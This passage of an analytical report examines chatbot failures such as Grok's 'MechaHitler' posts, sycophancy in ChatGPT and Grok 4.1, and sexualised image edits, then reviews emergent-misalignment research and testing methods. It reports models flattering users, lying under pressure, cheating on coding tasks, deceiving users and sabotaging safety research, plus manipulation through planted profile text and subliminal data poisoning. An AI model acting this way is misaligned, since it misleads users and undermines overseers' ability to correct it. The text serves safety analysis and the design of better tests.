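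Musk's complaint about "garbage" in the foundation model is consistent with this. In the same post, which Maginative reproduced, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "mechahitler" and a caricature of the left. Developers had evidently found that a few sentences in the prompt could push the model from one extreme towards the other. Both characters came from training, and the prompt affected which one appeared.

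xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and it soon gave outsiders something they could examine. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit, which told the model to rely on its own independent analysis. He could see what xAI had changed and users could test whether it worked, neither of which was possible for the hidden lines of 7 July. Even so, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had published no system card, the usual document describing a new model's safety tests.

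### Known and shipped anyway

It is hard to prove that companies release chatbots despite knowing the danger, even though it is easy to believe. Large companies employ people who worry about many things, so anyone who searches afterwards will usually find a warning. A warning is stronger evidence if it described the actual harm and reached someone who could stop the release before the decision was made.

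By that standard, the case against OpenAI over HH is moderate. The company admits that it weighed its testers' doubts and overrode them, but it describes those doubts as vague. Krueger's warning was clearer and concerned an earlier product. xAI's later record includes stronger examples.

In November 2025 xAI replaced Grok 4 with Grok 4.1. As with HH, users preferred the new model. They chose it in 64.78% of blind comparisons during a two-week trial in which xAI (2025) quietly gave early builds to a growing share of users. But the new model was also more sycophantic, a tendency the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists under "concerning propensities". Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reported that the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.23 for the one that doesn't. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops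 emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that the rate of lying under pressure also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

xAI could not claim that it had no way of knowing about the problem, because it had the test that OpenAI lacked and saw the score roughly triple before it released the model. It may have considered a rate of 0.19 tolerable, since a company has to weigh one fault against other improvements. Publishing the figures was more honest than most of its earlier conduct.

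That same month Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts at the time. Users probably did ask for the funniest comparisons, but a tendency to agree with users wouldn't explain why Grok favoured its owner. The praise looks more like Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's opinions, though xAI offered no evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

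The most serious case came around the new year, when Grok edited photographs of real women to put them in sexual poses or revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that xAI's policy forbade sexualising children.

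People inside Musk's companies had predicted this, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In December, xAI built its editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them.

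Commercial pressure is easier to document at xAI than at OpenAI. Musk had championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Ani, a flirtatious companion character, had instructions to be extremely jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members. According to a report carried by KEYT, staff raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk, who had long been unhappy about "over-censoring".

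Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and confusion may explain some of what happened, as well as recklessness. Safety staff at X told the *Post* that they struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and that when hostile prompts made Grok do something unexpected, the company fixed the fault at once. Grok also posted an apology, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the bot to write it and that the company had said nothing. Still, people repeatedly warned of this particular harm, and the company made the tool more widely available afterwards. That is good evidence for this position, and better than anything in the ChatGPT case.

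Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported that a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, makes similar allegations about Grok in a lawsuit over his dismissal. He says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, rejected it. If that is true, the people who ran xAI disagreed about safety testing, and saying "the company knew" leaves that out.

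xAI has since changed its training. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a second language model now judges Grok's answers for faults such as deception and sycophancy, and lowers the reward when it finds them. This addresses what the model tends to do, but it didn't protect Grok from every kind of manipulation. In August 2026 users got it to make false accusations against Musk and call for his killing. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), citing Futurism, explained that they had planted the claims in their own profiles, which Grok then repeated. More than a year after the Hitler posts, strangers' text could still lead it astray.

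### What a new reward or prompt can and cannot explain

A chatbot can turn harmful without becoming more capable. If xAI's accounts of the February and May incidents are right, a few lines of text changed Grok's behaviour while its weights stayed the same. The evidence for ChatGPT is less clear, because engineers had also tuned the April candidates for science and coding, and Altman announced that HH had improved in "intelligence and personality". But new instructions reduced the flattery overnight, and GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating. If greater capability had caused the flattery, GPT-5 should have flattered people more.

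Existing ability still matters, because a reward or a prompt can only bring out what a model can already do. A weaker chatbot told to mirror extremists would have produced clumsy slogans. A company may add an ability without causing harm, then discover the next year, after a small change to the instructions, how much damage that ability can do.

GG is a difficult case because the update that made it more sycophantic also improved its mathematics, science and coding. It was also the default during many of the conversations that later alarmed doctors and courts. The flattery may have come entirely from the rewards, or a more capable model may have been better at sustaining a user's delusion for weeks. To test these explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain the March model with the older rewards and compare the two versions in long conversations. The same experiment would be needed when a model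 cheats on difficult tasks, because a new skill and a bad incentive often appear together in those cases.

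## Could the failures have been predicted or caught in testing?

Retraining GPT-4o could show what caused its flattery, but not whether anybody should have predicted it. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, so the best evidence of foresight is a warning dated before the failure. Developers could have acted on some of the warnings that exist, but others were too broad to give much idea of what to test.

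### Warnings from before the failures

In March 2021, about 20 months before ChatGPT's release, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that models trained on vast amounts of web text absorb its prejudices, and that adding more text does not fix this. They also expected that readers would see meaning and intention in fluent text whether or not it had any, and that extremists would use language models to produce propaganda.

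The warning about prejudice matches Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which drew on memes people had shared online for years. The warning about readers matches users who came to treat a chatbot as a friend. But both warnings would have applied to almost any large language model, and a developer could not have used them to work out which prompts to worry about. The extremists Bender and colleagues had in mind were outsiders misusing a model, whereas Grok posted on X under its own name.

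Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind were more specific in December 2021. Their *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* lists 21 risks in six groups, one of which covers programs that hold conversations. They warned that people who think of such a program as human-like may rely on it too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private. Families later alleged something similar about Character.AI, whose characters insisted that they were real. Testers could have used this warning, because it identifies a kind of product and a kind of user. But a list of 21 risks is likely to include something that resembles whatever goes wrong, and a company still has to decide which to test for first.

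Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the mechanism behind ChatGPT's flattery three and a half years in advance. Her September 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some are scheming to take over, and others are sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. She argued that training a model on people's approval could produce a sycophant, because an answer that merely pleases can score as well as one that helps.

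OpenAI's first explanation of its April 2025 update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, is almost a summary of that passage. But Cotra was thinking of far more powerful systems that might deceive people to keep their approval, and she did not predict a chatbot that would congratulate somebody for stopping their medication.

Researchers had measured sycophancy in chatbots by October 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and found sycophancy in all of them. They also found that in the kind of preference data developers use for training, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models that imitate their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Perez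 and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that models tended to repeat users' opinions.

This is the best of the dated warnings. It identified the fault and the training that encourages it, measured the fault in an OpenAI model 18 months before OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, and included tests that OpenAI could have copied. It gave much less indication of how dangerous the fault could be, because the tests dealt mainly with factual questions and feedback on users' work, not with people in a crisis.

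Some people who write about alignment still count sycophancy as a failure of prediction. In one online discussion, a participant said that dictators lose touch with reality because nobody dares to contradict them, and that hardly anyone had imagined giving everybody a flatterer of their own. Somebody replied that Isaac Asimov had. In his 1941 story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear to avoid hurting them, and so hurts them more. Others find sycophancy unsurprising because it is a case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known example from 2016, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

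The complaint is fair about the form the failure took. Cotra and Sharma explained why a chatbot would flatter people, but they did not describe someone losing touch with reality over weeks of agreeable conversation. Weizenbaum came closer in 1976, when he wrote about delusional thinking in people who had used ELIZA, although that program was far too simple to flatter them. None of the three warnings from 2021 describes anything like Bing Chat's argument with a user about what year it was.

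### An experiment that went wrong in an unexpected way

In early 2025, however, a team of safety researchers accidentally found a problem that few of their colleagues had expected.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user, apparently a novice, asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. It also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, chose leading Nazis as its ideal dinner guests and said that AI should enslave humans.

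In Filan's 2025 interview *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI and worked on the experiment, calls the discovery an accident. His team had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model reasonably rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, but then rated its own alignment at only 40. The researcher Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. It gave malicious answers when the team turned to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. A safety test made up only of dangerous requests could easily have missed this behaviour.

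The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked out, and about 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. To find the cause, the team trained other versions on altered data.

| Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Malicious answers on many unrelated subjects |
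| Secure code in reply to nearly the same requests | Little or no misalignment, at most 1–2% |
| Insecure code that the user wants for a security class | Misalignment mostly disappears |
| Examples of complying with dangerous requests | The model helps with harmful tasks but is rarely malicious otherwise |
| Number sequences containing 666, 1488 and the like | Malicious answers |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misalignment only when the trigger appears |

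The comparison with the security class is the most informative because the code is just as bad and only the user's reason has changed. The assistant's apparent deception of somebody seems to be what matters. This fits the persona account, in which training makes the assistant a more malicious character rather than just teaching it one bad habit.

The effect also depended on the model. Quanta Magazine reports that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often, and that GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. When the team later tried the newer GPT-4.1, the rate on the eight main questions rose from about 20% to about 60%, a figure Evans gave Filan from memory. In Qureshi's 2026 interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that a model has to understand why a hidden flaw harms the user before it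 can learn anything general from it. A developer who ran the experiment on a small model first might have found nothing to worry about. This supports the weaker claim about capability shifts, that a fault can stay hidden until a model is strong enough to show it.

The effect doesn't always require a strong model, though. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Bad medical advice is presumably easier for a small model to recognise as harmful than a subtle flaw in a program.

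### Did anyone see it coming?

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Participants read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be (Evans, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*). They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

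Evans told Qureshi in 2026 that he still knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. He called the poll "a little survey", so it can't show what the whole field believed. It did avoid hindsight bias, because participants didn't know which results were real. But almost any strange result looks unlikely in a long list of possibilities. Comparing the researchers' ratings of the real and made-up results would help show how badly their expectations failed.

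Once the results were public, many people on Twitter said they were obvious. Mowshowitz thought most of them were misremembering what they had believed. The commentator Janus asked why they had never mentioned it if they had expected it. Colin Fraser, who had made a relevant prediction, was still surprised. He had correctly expected that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but he had not predicted anything as extreme as praise for Hitler.

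The same disagreement appeared in the referees' reports on Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a later version of the work for *Nature*. One anonymous referee called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another said it was not surprising, because research from 2024 had already found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. If one direction controls all refusals, a narrow set of examples could plausibly switch them all off.

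Betley's team replied that a model that no longer refuses is different from a malicious one, and their controls support this. The version trained to comply with dangerous requests helped people do harm when they asked, but it seldom gave malicious answers unprompted. The insecure-code version often still refused dangerous requests, yet it gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful. The earlier finding therefore explains why a model stops refusing much better than it explains unprompted malice such as the Nazi dinner party answer.

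The Waluigi effect is a better candidate for a dated prediction. Nardo argued in March 2023 that training a chatbot to be good makes the exact opposite easier to bring out, and Branwen asked whether the experiment was finally hard evidence for this. It is partial evidence, since a well-behaved assistant did turn into something like a cartoon villain after a small push. But Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given that April, that this change also occurs in models that have had no training on human preferences. Earlier training in good behaviour therefore can't be the cause, though Nardo's argument would suggest that it is.

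Some alignment researchers make a broader claim. One wrote that emergent misalignment was exactly the sort of thing they would have predicted five years earlier, because they expected training to generalise in all kinds of crazy ways. That expectation was correct, but it would have fit many other results equally well, such as a model that answered only in rhyme after training on insecure code. It could have given a company reason to be cautious, but the company still wouldn't have known what to look for.

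The result also surprised people who expect the worst from AI, such as Yudkowsky, who said that he "wouldn't have called this outcome" and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If teaching a model one bad thing makes it bad in general, training it to be good in one respect might also make it better in others. He doubted that this would hold for a superintelligence. Still, the misaligned model behaved like a villain from human stories, which one would not expect from a system with "alien drives".

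Evans told Filan that the effect was not hard to find and that models may have been capable of it for years, yet nobody had noticed it before November 2024. If safety researchers could overlook it for so long, a developer's failure to predict a new fault is weak evidence of carelessness. Failure to predict sycophancy is stronger evidence, because researchers had already measured it and published their findings.

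### How large is the effect?

Critics have questioned the size of the effect as well as whether it was surprising. The sceptical referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 3% or less of the questions fixed in advance. Betley and his co-authors replied that they aimed to show that the effect exists, and that its exact size varies with the model and the questions.

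Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced a much larger effect than the original experiment. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent in 99% of their replies, while the best open model in the original experiment gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and was incoherent in a third of its replies. A reader of their paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, objected that the new training data, questions followed by bad advice, resembled the test, which also asks for advice. The reader thought this showed that misalignment spreads from one subject to another less easily than people claimed. The researchers answered that it is a big step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that someone murder their husband. They had also checked whether the models kept returning to the subject of their training, and found that 90% of the misaligned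 answers from the model trained on extreme-sports advice had nothing to do with sport.

Scoring is another weakness. In most of these experiments a second language model judges the answers, and it can mistake a writing style for misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on fiction that began answering questions in the style of a story. The judge marked many of these answers as misaligned, although the model had arguably just picked up that style from its training data. Some published rates of misalignment are therefore probably too high.

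For a company deciding whether to release a model, the difference between 3% and 20% hardly matters, because either would be disastrous in a public chatbot. Rates like these are also easy to detect. If a model gives a malicious answer to 6% of harmless questions, the chance that 50 such questions all get a decent reply is

$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.05.$$

An afternoon's work would catch the problem 19 times out of 20, provided somebody thought of asking a programming model about dinner parties.

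It is less certain that emergent misalignment has happened to a chatbot in public use. One referee noted the similarity to Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and raised the possibility that it had occurred "in the wild". The wording is similar, but xAI attributed the posts to instructions, which can make a model take on a character without any fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that xAI had trained Grok on a narrow set of bad examples.

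Better evidence comes from inside the laboratories. Evans told Qureshi about a study in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive users about its goals, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the company ran it on real code. A similar experiment at OpenAI had increased deception and sabotage of oversight but had not produced broad malice. Evans also described models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request so that its staff could measure dangerous abilities. These models were somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had not intended and did not know at first.

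### What a test can miss

Most chatbot failures that have harmed the public are much rarer than the misalignment in these experiments, so random testing can easily miss them. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day would fail this way about 1,000 times a day.

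A clean result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1,000 random conversations contain no failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, because

$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

At 10 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 failures.

Choosing test conversations carefully can help far more than running more of them. Suppose the failure happens only in long, emotional conversations, which make up 1% of the total, and one in 100 of those goes wrong. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. A tester who samples at random needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, while one who tests only long, emotional conversations needs about 300.

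A company could have used the specific warnings in either Weidinger's or Sharma's paper to choose which 300 conversations to try, whereas a general warning to "expect to be surprised" would not have helped it choose. However, a tester who concentrates on the wrong 1% will find nothing, so a sensible company would divide its effort between known dangers and a broad search.

### Testing the product that people use

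Even a well-chosen test can give misleading results if it runs on a different product from the one people use. Testers usually reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it thousands of prompts cheaply. Most users reach it through a website or an app, where the company adds its own filters and instructions.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT website. The researchers took 14 conversation openings from an existing test, SpiralBench, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudo-scientific theories. They tried each opening on both models in both settings, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded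 every reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or recommending outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the ChatGPT website. Its score for bad behaviour, which combined frequency and strength, was nearly twice as high through the API, and it recommended outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, though the difference was smaller, so testers can't assume that the API exaggerates the danger. OpenAI offered these API versions specifically so that outsiders could evaluate the models in ChatGPT, and the researchers had expected them to behave much the same as the website versions.

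On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour, though GPT-5 still showed almost one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two recommended outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is safer because a user who is becoming more deluded needs help most towards the end. A single score for the whole conversation would not show this difference.

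Test results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the researchers found that GPT-5, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. The simulated user was not always believable. In one conversation it said it was calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, and finally at the hospital, all while still typing, and GPT-5 accepted the story. The larger problem is that the conversations lasted only 20 turns, while people who have lost touch with reality have often talked to a chatbot for hours a day over many days. The researchers also could not test the effect of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which they suspect makes delusions worse. Their test could have caught GPT-4o's tendency to encourage delusions, but not all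 the effects of that tendency on a person over a month.

### Screening the training data

A developer can also find and remove harmful examples from the data before training. This might work with the original insecure code, since programs exist that find security holes. But Evans and his colleagues have since fine-tuned a model on data with no harmful examples to remove. The data consisted of 90 facts about a person, such as his favourite composer. Each fact was harmless on its own, but together they fitted Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. According to the introduction to Qureshi's interview, the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

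Evans's team chose the facts on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary data often has the same effect. But a company that screens its data one example at a time can't treat a clean result as proof that the data is safe.

Fiction is particularly hard to screen, because removing every convincing villain from the training data would mean removing many novels. Filters may also miss data that passes on a trait without mentioning it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series that summarises new research, reported in early 2026 that this kind of "subliminal" poisoning can survive even idealised filters.

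Developers therefore need to test the finished model as well, but these tests can also be falsely reassuring. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (April 2026), several remedies suppress emergent misalignment on the standard test questions. They include mixing ordinary examples into the bad training data and training the model further to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the bad data, so a company that asked only the standard questions would wrongly conclude that it had fixed the model.

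### Which failures better tests would have caught

Existing testing methods could have caught most of the well-known failures. For several, a suitable test already existed or somebody could have devised one in a day.

| Failure | A test that would probably have caught it | What might still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tay's offensive posts | A few minutes of deliberate abuse, including "repeat after me" | Tay kept learning from users after its release |
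| Bing Chat's hostility | Long conversations with argumentative or curious users | Staff might have dismissed the results, as with the complaint from India |
| ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 | A sycophancy test with the power to stop a release | Managers might have preferred the favourable user ratings |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | Ordinary questions after every change to the prompt | Whoever made the change had bypassed the review |
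| Grok's praise of Hitler | Replies to hateful posts, using the complete live instructions | Testers might not have known about the outdated lines |
| Delusions that grow over weeks | Long simulated conversations with memory switched on | The simulated user might not react like a vulnerable person |

The case that the failure could have been predicted or caught is strongest for ChatGPT's flattery. Sharma's results on sycophancy were public, Anthropic had a test for it, and OpenAI's own testers vaguely sensed that something was wrong. A sycophancy score would have given them something to weigh against the A/B results. It might not have been enough to stop the release, since xAI later had such a score for Grok 4.1, saw it rise and released the model anyway.

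Anyone who tested Grok with a question about baseball could have noticed the "white genocide" replies within minutes. But an employee who skips the review can also skip a voluntary test, so xAI would have needed software that blocked any new system prompt until the tests had run.

Grok's praise of Hitler would have been harder to catch, because the worst replies came in response to other people's posts. Neutral questions might have produced nothing alarming. Testers would have had to give the bot threads like the ones it replied to on X, which was an obvious thing to try after Microsoft's experience with Tay.

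Slowly growing delusions are the hardest to test for, so developers also have to look for them after release. They can do this without reading every conversation. OpenAI, for example, later used a sample to estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. Grok's sexualised images of real women were the easiest to foresee, because employees had already seen users asking for them and had warned management. Another test would mainly have measured how often the tool complied.
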